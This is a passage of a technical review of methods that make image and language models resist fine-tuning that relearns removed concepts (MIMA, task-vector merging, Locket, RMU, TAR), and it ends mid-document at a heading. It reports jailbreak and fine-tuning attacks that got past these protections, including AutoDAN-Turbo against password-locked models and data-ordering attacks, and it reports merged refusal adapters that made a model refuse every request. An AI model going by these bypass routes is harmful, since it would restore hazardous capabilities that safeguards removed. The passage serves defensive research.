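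The inverse of S needs a separate check when implementing the formula, because W can satisfy WCᵀ = V without it. If S replaces S⁻¹ in both places, the two factors still cancel and every concept gets the right output, but outputs on ordinary text can change far more. For example, one concept might have vector (1, 1) and a desired output of 1, with W₀ = (0, 0) and an S for ordinary text that has diagonal entries 100 and 1 and zeros elsewhere. The correct formula gives W ≈ (0.01, 0.99), which puts nearly all the change in the feature that ordinary text rarely uses. The formula without the inverse gives W ≈ (0.99, 0.01). Both produce an output of 1 on the concept, but the squared change on ordinary text is 0.99 with the correct formula and 98 without the inverse.

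### What the constrained merge adds

Suppose two concepts have word vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each copy has learned a weight vector equal to the word vector of the concept it trained on. Each copy then outputs 1 on that concept.

| Merge | Merged weights | Output on concept 1 | Output on concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Constrained | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

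Averaging loses a fifth of what each copy had learned. The constrained merge keeps all of it, since the first weight must be 1 and the second must satisfy 0.6 + 0.8w = 1, which gives w = 0.5. These two conditions determine both weights, so ordinary text has no influence in this example. In a real model, the text vectors have many more entries than there are concept words, so ordinary text determines what the conditions leave open.

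Averaging loses more when the concepts have less in common. The average of concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which halves each output, and averaging three concepts at right angles cuts each output to a third. A developer who used only averages would be training against an attacker who gets weaker with every added concept, whereas a real attacker who wants only one concept would not be weakened this way.

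For the averaged weights, the copies make no difference at all if each takes one plain gradient step. The average of θ − η∇L₁ and θ − η∇L₂ is

θ − η(∇L₁ + ∇L₂)/2,

which is one ordinary step on the average of the two losses. The same is true for any number of concepts. So in this simple version, the only part of MIMA's simulated attack that differs from ordinary joint fine-tuning is the constrained merge of the key and value matrices. An optimiser such as Adam, or more than one step per copy, would break the exact equality.

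The constrained merge is also easy to differentiate. In the example, let v₁ and v₂ be the outputs that the two copies give on their own concepts. The merged weights are

v₁(1, −0.75) + v₂(0, 1.25).

Raising v₁ by 0.1 changes the merged weights by (0.1, −0.075), which leaves the output on concept 2 unchanged because 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.075 = 0. The vectors multiplying v₁ and v₂ depend only on the text, so the gradient can pass back through the merge by matrix multiplication, without running an iterative solver in each round.

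The merge matches only the keys and values for particular words. The picture also depends on the queries and on all the averaged weights, so the merge doesn't make two copies of the whole image generator behave like one.

### MIMA's results

Zheng and Yeh tested MIMA on groups of two or three concepts, covering personalisation and the relearning of removed styles and objects. They compared it with two extensions of IMMA. Joint training applies IMMA to all the concepts at once, and composition combines single-concept immunisations into one model.

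On artistic styles, MIMA improved on the baselines by 18.95 and 10.94 points in the average similarity gap ratio. These gains are large, given that single-concept IMMA scored at most about 24 on this measure when averaged over artists.

The results for removed objects are easier to interpret because they measure how often the model draws the object after the attacker has trained a LoRA adapter.

| Protection | Accuracy on restricted objects after LoRA (%) | Relearned accuracy prevented (%) |
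|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 0 |
| The two baselines | 15.6 and 17.6 | 60 and 55 |
| MIMA | 1.42 | 96 |

The last column applies the formula for the similarity gap ratio to these accuracies. Both baselines prevented more than half of the relearning, so protecting several objects together is possible without the merge, but the attacker relearned much less with MIMA. The model immunised with MIMA had an accuracy of 77.1 per cent on other objects, compared with 81.7 per cent without immunisation.

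Accuracy on other objects fell by 4.6 points, compared with 21 points when IMMA protected a single object. This difference does not show that protecting more objects does less damage, because the two experiments started from different accuracies on other objects, 81.7 and 70.6 per cent, and covered different sets of objects. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same starting model and measure accuracy on the same harmless objects.

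Protection also depends on how the attacker fine-tunes the model. The relearning experiments prepared the model for LoRA attacks, and IMMA's only evidence that protection carries over between DreamBooth and Textual Inversion is a set of example pictures. When Li and colleagues raised the attacker's learning rate tenfold, MIMA's mean ratio over four groups of artists fell from 20.77 to −5.30.

### Why the results give no scaling law

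In Zheng and Yeh's experiments, the average ratio was higher for groups of three concepts than for groups of two when the concepts were styles, but lower when they were objects. Neither result shows how adding a concept changes protection, which a developer with a growing list of restricted concepts would like to know.

The main reason is that the groups contain different concepts, and some concepts are much easier to protect than others. In IMMA's single-concept tests, the DINO ratio was 15.0 for Kelly McKernan, 15.1 for Kirbi Fagan and 39.6 for Thomas Kinkade. The average for the first two is 15.0, and adding Kinkade raises it to 23.2 even if the protection for each artist stays the same. Objects vary just as much, since an attack on the unimmunised model recovers parachutes almost completely and cassette players hardly at all.

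When Li and colleagues reran MIMA under its original attack, two pairs of artists had ratios of 16.6 and 25.3, and two groups of three had 15.6 and 25.6. The average for pairs was almost the same as the average for groups of three, but groups of the same size differed by about 9 or 10 points. Some artists appeared in more than one group, so the four results aren't independent.

To measure scaling, an experimenter would have to follow the same concept as its group grows. For example, they could immunise against Van Gogh alone, then Van Gogh and Monet, then add Picasso, and measure the protection of Van Gogh each time. The experiment would need group sizes well beyond three, several orders of adding the concepts, and several random seeds. It would also need to keep the total amount of immunisation training comparable, because a fixed number of rounds must cover more concepts as the group grows.

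### What a language model would require

A search found no study that runs MIMA on a language model. Zheng and Yeh's published code supports Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li and colleagues tested immunisation on language models, but with a different method. Nguyen and colleagues' method for language models relies on flat regions of the loss and has no merging step.

The recipe of copying, fine-tuning, merging and raising the loss would work with any model trained by gradient descent. The constrained merge is harder to transfer to language models. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder sends the same word vectors to every cross-attention layer, and changing Wᵏ or Wᵛ does not change those vectors. In a language model, each layer computes its keys and values from the previous layer's output. If a merge changes the first layer, the second layer receives new inputs, and the matrix C prepared for it is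 out of date. The developer could merge one layer at a time and recompute C after each, but the gradient would then have to pass through those changes too.

Hazardous knowledge also has no single name. An attacker who wants Van Gogh's style can use a prompt with two words in it, whereas a forget set for biology may contain thousands of papers. A few long papers contain more words than a layer has independent directions, so a merge could not generally match every word exactly. A developer could replace the exact conditions with a compromise that minimises

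Σₙ ‖(W − Wₙ)Cₙᵀ‖² + λ‖(W − W₀)C_regᵀ‖²,

where Cₙ holds the layer's inputs on the text of concept n and λ sets the weight of ordinary text. With Sₙ = CₙᵀCₙ, the solution is

W = (Σₙ WₙSₙ + λW₀S)(Σₙ Sₙ + λS)⁻¹,

provided that the inverse exists. In the two-concept example this gives (1, 0.5) again as λ approaches zero. Whether it would produce a useful simulated attacker in a language model is an open question.

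The loss would also need more care, because most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, and raising the loss on the whole text would teach the model to write badly. The developer would probably have to raise the loss only on the hazardous answers and add a loss on a retain set. IMMA's objective has no retain loss, and its results on other objects suggest that this omission harms even an image generator.

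Memory is a more practical obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, and adding a full copy for each of three concepts brings the total to 56 gigabytes before counting gradients. Training small LoRA adapters instead of full copies would avoid most of this. It would not resolve the bigger uncertainty, which is whether the simulated attack is close enough to a real one. The simulated attack takes one step per round, and IMMA's relearning tests use 20 images, while someone attacking a language model may have a large corpus and train for thousands of steps.

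## Experiments on merging separately trained protections in language models

MIMA merges models only to simulate an attacker. Work on language models instead merges separately trained changes into the model that people use. This would suit a developer with a growing list of restricted concepts, because adding a chemistry protection to a model already protected against biology would take only one new training run and a merge. However, the two protections could interfere with each other.

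### Unlearning by subtracting a task vector

The simplest version is negation. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, computes the task vector τ, and subtracts it from the original weights:

θ_new = θ_original − λτ,

where λ sets how much to subtract. Fine-tuning makes the copy better at the unwanted material, so moving the weights the opposite way should make the original worse at it. If fine-tuning took a single gradient step, τ would be −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set. Subtracting it would then be one step uphill on that loss. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the match is only rough.

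To unlearn several concepts, the developer can add up their vectors and subtract the total, scaled by λ. Where the vectors overlap, this can change the shared weights too much. Suppose fine-tuning on hazardous biology changes three weights by (1, 2, 0) and fine-tuning on hazardous chemistry changes them by (1, 0, 2). The first weight might serve scientific vocabulary that both fields use, along with a lot of harmless science. Subtracting both vectors with λ = 1 changes that weight by −2, twice as much as unlearning either field alone would. Setting λ to 0.5 reduces the change to −1 but also halves the changes to the weights specific to each field.

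Negating even one vector can seriously damage a model. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested negation on two small Llama-3.2 models with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The experimenter trains the model on the full set and then tries to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of it. The table shows averages across these three tasks and includes extraction strength, a measure of how much of the original answers the model can still reproduce.

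| Model | Forget set, 1B | Retain set, 1B | Forget set, 3B | Retain set, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.899 | 0.884 |
| Plain negation | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.058 | 0.304 |
| Negation weighted by gradients | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.082 | 0.563 |
| Negation weighted by squared gradients | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.092 | 0.613 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.066 | 0.887 |

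Plain negation removed the forget set but also most of the retain set. The two weighted versions are the remedy that Cai and colleagues propose. They multiply the subtraction at each weight by

w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|),

where g_f and g_r are that weight's gradients on the forget and retain sets. A weight with g_f = 3 and g_r = 1 gets 75 per cent of the subtraction, and one with the values reversed gets 25 per cent. Squaring the gradients makes these 90 and 10 per cent. The squared version roughly doubled what each model kept of the retain set, at the cost of slightly weaker forgetting. The 3B model still lost almost a third of its retain-set score.

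These tests removed one forget set at a time. With several forget sets, the developer would have to decide what to include in each retain set. If the retain set for the biology vector included hazardous chemistry, the weighting would preserve chemistry knowledge that the developer also wants to remove.

TOFU is also an easier case than hazardous knowledge. The experimenter has the model from before it learned about the authors, so the task vector can capture the model learning those facts from scratch. A model that picked up virology in pretraining already knows much of the forget set, so a task vector made by fine-tuning it on virology captures mainly what it still had to learn.

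### Three rules for combining vectors

A plain sum adds the vectors weight by weight, and an average divides the sum by the number of vectors. TIES sets the entries with the smallest magnitude in each vector to zero, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude at each weight, and averages the remaining entries that have that sign. Sign consensus averages the vectors only at weights where all of them have the same sign and sets the rest to zero.

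The table applies the rules to three invented vectors, with TIES keeping the larger half of each vector's entries.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vector B | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vector C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Plain sum | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Sign consensus | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

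At weight 4, C has a large change and the others have small changes in the opposite direction. Adding the changes together nearly cancels C's, while TIES keeps all of C's change and sign consensus drops it.

The best result depends on whether the vectors target the same concept. If A, B and C are three attempts to unlearn one concept, differences in sign are probably noise, and it makes sense to drop the changes where they occur. If the vectors target biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a weight that matters only for cybersecurity may have an arbitrary sign in the other two. If those two signs are random, both would match the cybersecurity vector's sign only a quarter of the time, so sign consensus would discard three quarters of such changes.

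In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2025) applied sign consensus to image models with one forget target at a time, a setting that suits the method. For each of eight image datasets, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, between 10 and 30 times with different training settings. They then merged the resulting vectors and subtracted the merged vector. The averages for the smallest CLIP model were as follows.

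| Vector subtracted | Accuracy on dataset to forget (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet, to retain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 63.3 |
| Best single vector | 23.6 | 60.6 |
| Average | 22.5 | 60.6 |
| TIES | 26.2 | 61.1 |
| Sign consensus | 20.8 | 60.4 |

Sign consensus made the model forget the most for nearly the same loss on ImageNet, and TIES did worse than the best single vector. Kim and colleagues also checked their explanation by reversing the rule. On a dataset of car models, accuracy after unlearning was 27.4 per cent when they kept only the weights with matching signs and 40.2 per cent when they kept only those with conflicting signs, so the weights with matching signs did carry more of what the model had to forget.

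The merging rule improved results less than the way Kim and colleagues trained the vectors did. When they fine-tuned a linearised version of the same model, the best single vector alone reduced accuracy on the forget datasets to 8.9 per cent, and merging by sign consensus reduced it to 8.0 per cent.

### Merging two versions of the same unlearning

SemEval-2025, a set of research competitions, included a task on unlearning sensitive content from OLMo-7B, an open language model. The forget set contained invented creative writing, invented biographies with personal details, and real documents from the model's training data. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that placed second among 26 teams.

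In one experiment, two LoRA adapters were trained on the same forget and retain sets with the same loss but different settings, then merged with TIES. One adapter made the model forget too much and the other too little. The forget set had three kinds of text, but both adapters were trained on all three, so the merge did not combine a separate protection for each kind.

The competition's overall score is the mean of three parts. The task score is high if the model loses the forget set and keeps the retain set. The MMLU score measures general knowledge. The privacy score comes from an attack that predicts whether a text was in the training data. An attack result of 0.5 is no better than guessing and gives a privacy score of 1, while results near 0 or 1 give a privacy score near 0.

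| Model | Task score | Privacy score | MMLU | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot too much, local test | 0.968 | 0.045 | 0.431 | 0.481 |
| Forgot too little, local test | 0.659 | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.504 |
| Merged, local test | 0.939 | 0.997 | 0.480 | 0.806 |
| Merged, official test | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |

The merged model's large lead in the local test comes mainly from its privacy score. The merge preserved most of the first model's forgetting and recovered general knowledge, with a task score slightly below the first model's and an MMLU score slightly below the second's. The attack result was 0.022 for one model and 0.818 for the other, and the merged model's happened to be 0.501. This balance did not carry over to the organisers' unreleased data, where the privacy score dropped to 0.048, about the same as for the model that had forgotten too much. Xu and colleagues suggest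 that the two datasets differed.

In the local test, TIES scored far better than a linear combination of the adapters, which reached 0.244 overall. However, the scores did not reflect some obvious damage. The merged model answered with a long string of sixes both when asked for a forgotten person's email address and when asked which city has the Eiffel Tower. On 50 common-knowledge questions worded like those in the forget set, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.35. A developer unlearning hazardous chemistry would want to test the model on harmless chemistry questions in the same format as the forget set, because this problem barely showed up in the MMLU score.

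### Computing the part to subtract

In *UNMERGE*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) start from the total change that ordinary training on all the data makes to a model. They then calculate which part to remove, without fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on the forget set.

For each layer, they run the forget and retain sets through the model and find a few main directions in the layer's inputs for each set. They then look for a change that cancels the effect of training along the forget directions, has little effect along the retain directions, and stays small. The exact solution multiplies the change along each forget direction by

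1 / (1 + a + bσ²),

where σ measures the overlap with the retain directions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. The constants a and b set the penalties on the size of the change and on damage to the retain set. With a = 0 and b = 4, the method removes a direction with no overlap in full, half of one with σ = 0.5, and a fifth of one with σ = 1. In practice Tang and colleagues stop the calculation early in their main experiments, so the result is approximate, and they scale it before subtracting.

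The main tests of Unmerge used image classifiers. Each test removed a group of five related classes, such as five kinds of tree, from a pretrained network fine-tuned on 100 classes, treating the group as one forget set. Averaged over three groups, accuracy on the retained classes' test images was 72.8 per cent after plain negation, 73.5 after NegMerge and 79.3 after the best version of Unmerge, compared with 80.5 for a model retrained without the group. Accuracy on the removed classes was lowest after Unmerge, at 0.1 per cent, compared with 2.3 for negation and 3.4 for NegMerge.

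The evidence for language models is one preliminary test on TOFU with the 3B Llama model. Forget quality is a p-value from comparing the model with one that never saw the forget set, so higher is better. Unmerge reached a forget quality of 0.13 and a utility of 0.630, while RMU, the unlearning method from the conference version of the WMDP paper, reached 0.09 and 0.633. The two results are close, and a single test can't establish which method is better.

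The overlap calculation may be useful for several concepts even if the unlearning method is not. Tang and colleagues used it to compare a forget set with a retain set before changing any weights, and found less overlap in the later layers of their image classifiers. A developer could similarly compare the forget sets for biology and chemistry to estimate where two protections would conflict by changing the same directions. Experiments still need to test whether this estimate predicts interference in a language model.

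### When subtraction is exact

Subtracting many vectors works perfectly if the developer added the same vectors earlier. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of a language model on each task, where a task may be one person's posts, and add all the task vectors to the original model. If that person later asks for deletion, subtracting their vector leaves exactly the sum of the others. A developer who doesn't store every vector must be able to repeat the fine-tuning and get identical weights, which requires the same random seed, software and hardware.

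With TIES, a task can't be removed just by subtracting its vector. The sign TIES chooses for each weight depends on all the vectors, so removing one can change how the others combine. Plain sums avoid this problem but lose accuracy as the number of tasks grows. SIFT-Masks, a method by Kuo and colleagues, picks a random sign for every weight before any training and allows training on each task to change a weight only in that direction. It also stores a mask for each task that marks the weights changed, and the model applies that mask when it serves the task. Because the signs and masks don't depend on other tasks, a task can still be deleted by subtracting its vector.

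Tests of SIFT-Masks used language models with 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters and merged up to 2,500 models. The method improved accuracy by 5 to 80 per cent over plain merging and used up to 250 times less computation for unlearning than other merging methods.

The method has a narrow use against hazardous knowledge. It can remove a dataset that the developer added through this kind of fine-tuning, but not what the model learned in pretraining, because that knowledge has no separate vector. It also doesn't resist relearning, because the result matches a model that never saw the deleted data, and an attacker can train such a model on that data in the usual way.

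### Locket: one refusal adapter for each feature

In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) merge separate protections for different concepts in a language model, which is closer to the problem of protecting several concepts at once. Their aim is to let a chatbot company sell features such as mathematics or coding separately, with the model refusing requests for features that a customer has not bought. They suggest that the same method could lock dangerous features, but they tested it only on harmless ones.

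Each feature has its own LoRA adapter, trained to make the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the system merges the adapters for the features that customer lacks and attaches the result to an unchanged base model. Ten features require ten adapters, whereas a separate model for each combination of locked features would mean training 1,023 models.

The training data pair each prompt x with a fixed refusal c and the correct answer r. Ordinary refusal training would raise the probability of c and lower that of r. He and colleagues add latent adversarial training, which prepares the model for hostile prompts by disturbing its internal activations directly. If δ is the disturbance and π gives the model's probabilities, the loss is

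L = −log π(c | x, δ) − log(1 − π(r | x, δ)).

Each round has two stages. The first holds the weights fixed and searches for a disturbance δ, within a size limit, that makes the correct answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The second holds δ fixed and adjusts the adapter to lower the loss L, so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. Another loss keeps the model's outputs on ordinary conversations close to those of the base model.

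### Why adding the adapters makes the model refuse everything

Each adapter worked alone, but after an ordinary merge the model also refused requests for unlocked features, sometimes by repeating "sorry". He and colleagues attribute this to a shared part of the adapters that strengthens refusal. They think adding several adapters strengthens it so much that the model refuses every prompt.

The remedy limits the merged update's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the most it can stretch any input. For each layer, the limit is the largest spectral norm among the single adapters, multiplied by a setting s between 0 and 1. If the norm of the attached adapters' sum exceeds this limit, the method scales the whole sum down to meet it.

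As an example, suppose two adapters have diagonal update matrices in some layer, with s = 1. The first diagonal entry represents refusal in general, and each of the others represents recognising one locked feature.

| Update | General refusal | Feature A | Feature B | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter A | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Adapter B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Sum after rescaling | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

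Rescaling returns general refusal to its strength in a single adapter, but it halves each feature-specific part. With n adapters, each specific part shrinks to 0.4/n, or 0.1 for four features. If the adapters had nothing in common, as with updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum would still have a norm of 1 and need no rescaling. The cap therefore weakens the specific parts most when the adapters overlap heavily, and it weakens them further as the number of locks grows.

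He and colleagues compared this rule with eight standard alternatives on DeepSeek-7B-Math, locking three features and leaving one open. Seven reduced the open feature's score to zero or close to it. The eighth, a variant of TIES that first drops some changes at random, kept the open feature working but failed to lock the others. TIES-style merging did best in the SemEval entry and worse than a single vector in NegMerge. Here it either broke the open feature or failed to lock the others, depending on the variant. A merging rule that works for one kind of protection may not work for another.

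### Results for each combination of locks

The main experiments used four features: mathematics (M), writing database queries in SQL (Q), summarising conversations (S), and general knowledge from MMLU (U). In the table, the first number in each cell is for DeepSeek-7B-Math and the second for Llama-3-8B. Scores are accuracy for M and U, and word overlap with a reference answer for Q and S. A single 0 means both models scored 0.00 on a locked feature. The last column gives the success rate of the best of four automated attacks.

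| Locked | M | Q | S | U | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.67 | – |
| M | 0 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.23 / 0.34 | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Q | 0.45 / 0.28 | 0 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.71 | 0.05 / 0.03 |
| S | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0 | 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| U | 0.42 / 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
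| M, Q | 0 | 0 | 0.24 / 0.34 | 0.53 / 0.73 | Not tested |
| M, S | 0 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0 | 0.53 / 0.70 | Not tested |
| M, U | 0 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0 | Not tested |
| Q, S | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 / 0.69 | Not tested |
| Q, U | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0 | Not tested |
| S, U | 0.44 / 0.23 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| M, Q, S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 / 0.72 | Not tested |
| M, Q, U | 0 | 0 | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0 | Not tested |
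| M, S, U | 0 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Q, S, U | 0.45 / 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

Every lock worked on ordinary prompts in every combination. He and colleagues infer refusal from the low score, which could also come from wrong answers. But guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would give about 0.25, so a score of zero there suggests that the model was refusing.

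The main side effect was on mathematics. Locking general knowledge, which includes mathematical questions, lowered Llama's mathematics score from 0.28 to between 0.21 and 0.23. He and colleagues report a loss of utility of no more than 7 per cent, which is correct in percentage points, but the largest drop is a quarter of the original score. Hazardous biology and ordinary biology probably overlap at least as much as general knowledge and mathematics do.

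The attack results need more caution than the refusal results. He and colleagues attacked only models with one lock, reasoning that a prompt that beats a lock by itself also beats it in a combination. If so, the single-lock results are a best case for combinations. A combination could resist attacks less well, because rescaling shrinks the part of each adapter that is specific to its feature.

They also tuned s separately for each combination, using 100 examples from each test set, so the reported scores may be slightly optimistic. The number of combinations to tune doubles with each added feature, although tuning takes much less compute than training a new adapter.

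A further experiment on DeepSeek-7B-Math increased the number of locks to eight by adding locks for law, history, psychology, politics and philosophy, using data from MMLU. In this experiment, one lock weakened another.

| Number of locks | Latest feature locked | Law | History | Psychology | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 4 | Law | 0 | 0.46 (open) | 0.56 (open) | 0.43 (open) |
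| 5 | History | 0 | 0.02 | 0.54 (open) | 0.40 (open) |
| 6 | Psychology | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.44 (open) |
| 7 | Politics | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.34 (open) |
| 8 | Philosophy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The law lock blocked every law question until the developers added a psychology lock, after which the model answered some law questions again. This would be explained by the specific parts shrinking under the cap. He and colleagues point to the similarity of the MMLU subjects, and both may contribute. The score returned to zero with eight locks, but this is weak evidence that the locks work selectively, because every tested feature was locked and a model that refused everything would get the same scores.

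### Comparison with password-locking

Password-locking fine-tunes a model to give useful answers only when the prompt contains a password. Customers can share the password, and each new lock requires changing the model's weights again. He et al. built a version that refuses when the password is missing and compared it with Locket.

On DeepSeek-7B-Math, the password version locked mathematics completely when that was the only lock. Adding a lock on SQL almost undid this, raising the mathematics score without the password to 0.35, close to the original 0.40. On Llama-3-8B, the password version instead restricted too much. Locking mathematics alone reduced the SQL score from 0.88 to 0.01 and the general knowledge score from 0.67 to 0.06. Locket avoided both failures in these tests because its base model stays frozen and each adapter trains separately.

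Password-locking was also much easier to break. The strongest attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, automatically develops strategies for getting past refusals. It succeeded in 68 to 97 per cent of attempts against password-locking, depending on the model and feature, compared with 3 to 5 per cent against Locket. Any response without refusal words such as "sorry" counted as a success, so some successes may have been useless to an attacker, but that alone would not easily explain such a large gap.

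### Why the method needs query-only access

He and colleagues assume that customers can only send prompts and read responses. They allow the attacker to develop hostile prompts on a local copy of the locked model, but the model under attack stays on the provider's servers. They limit the attacker this way because earlier work on password-locked models showed that someone with the weights can unlock features by fine-tuning.

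Locket restricts what the model produces but does not prevent relearning, because the base model keeps all its knowledge. Anyone who held the base model and the adapters as separate files could leave the adapters off. Merging the adapters into the weights would remove that shortcut, but fine-tuning could still bring out the knowledge. Latent adversarial training doesn't address this, because it prepares the model for disturbed activations, not changed weights.

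A fine-tuning service is a less clear case. The provider could train the customer's adapter and then attach the locks on top, so the customer would never have access to an unlocked model. But the customer's adapter, trained on data the customer chose, would be one more change in the merge, and He and colleagues did not test whether the locks would still work with it.

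## Experiments on making language models resist relearning

Locket's locks fail once an attacker has the model's weights. Other groups have tried to build language models that resist relearning a restricted concept even when an attacker fine-tunes them. They test these models with longer and more varied attacks than the 20-image attacks on image generators, but they nearly always protect only one concept per model.

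### RMU and representation noising

Two methods from 2024 are common points of comparison for later work. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), from the conference version of the WMDP paper, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its forget loss as

L = E[ Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ],

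where h(t) is the activation at token t, u is the random vector and c sets its length. Another term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. If training succeeds, hazardous text produces much the same activation whatever it is about, which leaves later layers little to work with.

This loss does not account for an attacker, and fine-tuning can undo most of the protection. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested RMU on Llama-3-8B. RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 70.5 to 31.2 per cent, but after fine-tuning attacks, accuracy averaged 64.9 per cent across the 26 attacks tested.

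Representation noising, or RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise. Its protection lasts longer but also wears off. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a moderation model flagged 16 per cent of Llama-2-7B's answers to malicious prompts as harmful after 20 passes over the attacker's data, and 56 per cent after 100.

### TAR's training loop

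TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the method Tamirisa and colleagues propose, adds the attacker to the training. It begins with an ordinary unlearning step that pushes the activations at each token of hazardous text towards a random vector assigned to that token. The main loop then works like this:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the current model on hazardous text for 64 steps.
2. At regular points in this attack, such as every fourth step, measure how uncertain the copy is about the next word in a separate batch of hazardous text.
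3. Compute the weight change that would make the attacked copy more uncertain, and apply it to the model from before the attack.
4. In the same update, train the model on the retain set and keep its activations there close to their values after the unlearning step.

In symbols, each update is

θ ← θ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain),

where g_TR is the gradient from step 3, averaged over the points in the attack, g_retain is the gradient from step 4, and the two λs set their weights. An exact g_TR would have to account for how a change in θ alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift, so that the attacked weights are θ + δ and the gradient computed there also serves for θ. The loop runs 750 times, which comes to 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps for one field.

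Step 2 uses entropy to measure uncertainty. With a vocabulary of four words, a model that gives each word a probability of 0.25 has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum, while one that gives a single word 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17. Earlier work had tried to raise the attacker's loss instead. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps of the attack, but it then fell quickly. Maximising entropy eventually kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack.

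### TAR's results in three fields

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24. They varied the data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, and whether they trained all the weights or only an adapter. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. General ability here means accuracy on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the restricted field.

| Field | Protection | General ability | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (mean) |
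|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

After the attacks, TAR held accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and accuracy in biosecurity about 10 points above it. It also reduced general ability by 7.5 to 12.6 points. A developer can preserve more general ability by accepting weaker protection. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 in the biosecurity model raised general ability to 62.5 per cent, but also raised accuracy after attack to 39.9 per cent.

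Some attacks succeeded despite the averages, particularly those that trained adapters or used learning rates outside the range TAR had been trained against. An early version was also vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmless text first and hazardous text afterwards, which brought biosecurity accuracy to 58.7 per cent. That figure fell to 29.7 per cent once Tamirisa and colleagues added this attack to the simulated ones, so a developer can repair a weakness like this but has to find it before release.

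Protection against real attacks lasted longer as Tamirisa and colleagues increased the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps. In five attacks of 1,000 steps, each with the data in a different order, the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps and then varied from run to run.

A model trained with TAR but without the initial unlearning step scored 47.3 per cent on biosecurity before the attacks and 35.5 per cent after them, so fine-tuning on biology made it worse at biology. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that when TAR kept hazardous accuracy low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was low too. The attacker ends up with a damaged model, and so does a harmless user whose training data happens to contain some restricted material.

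TAR was less effective at preserving refusal. After five attacks on models trained to refuse harmful requests, hostile prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent without it. TAR also lowered the score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

### One TAR model for each field

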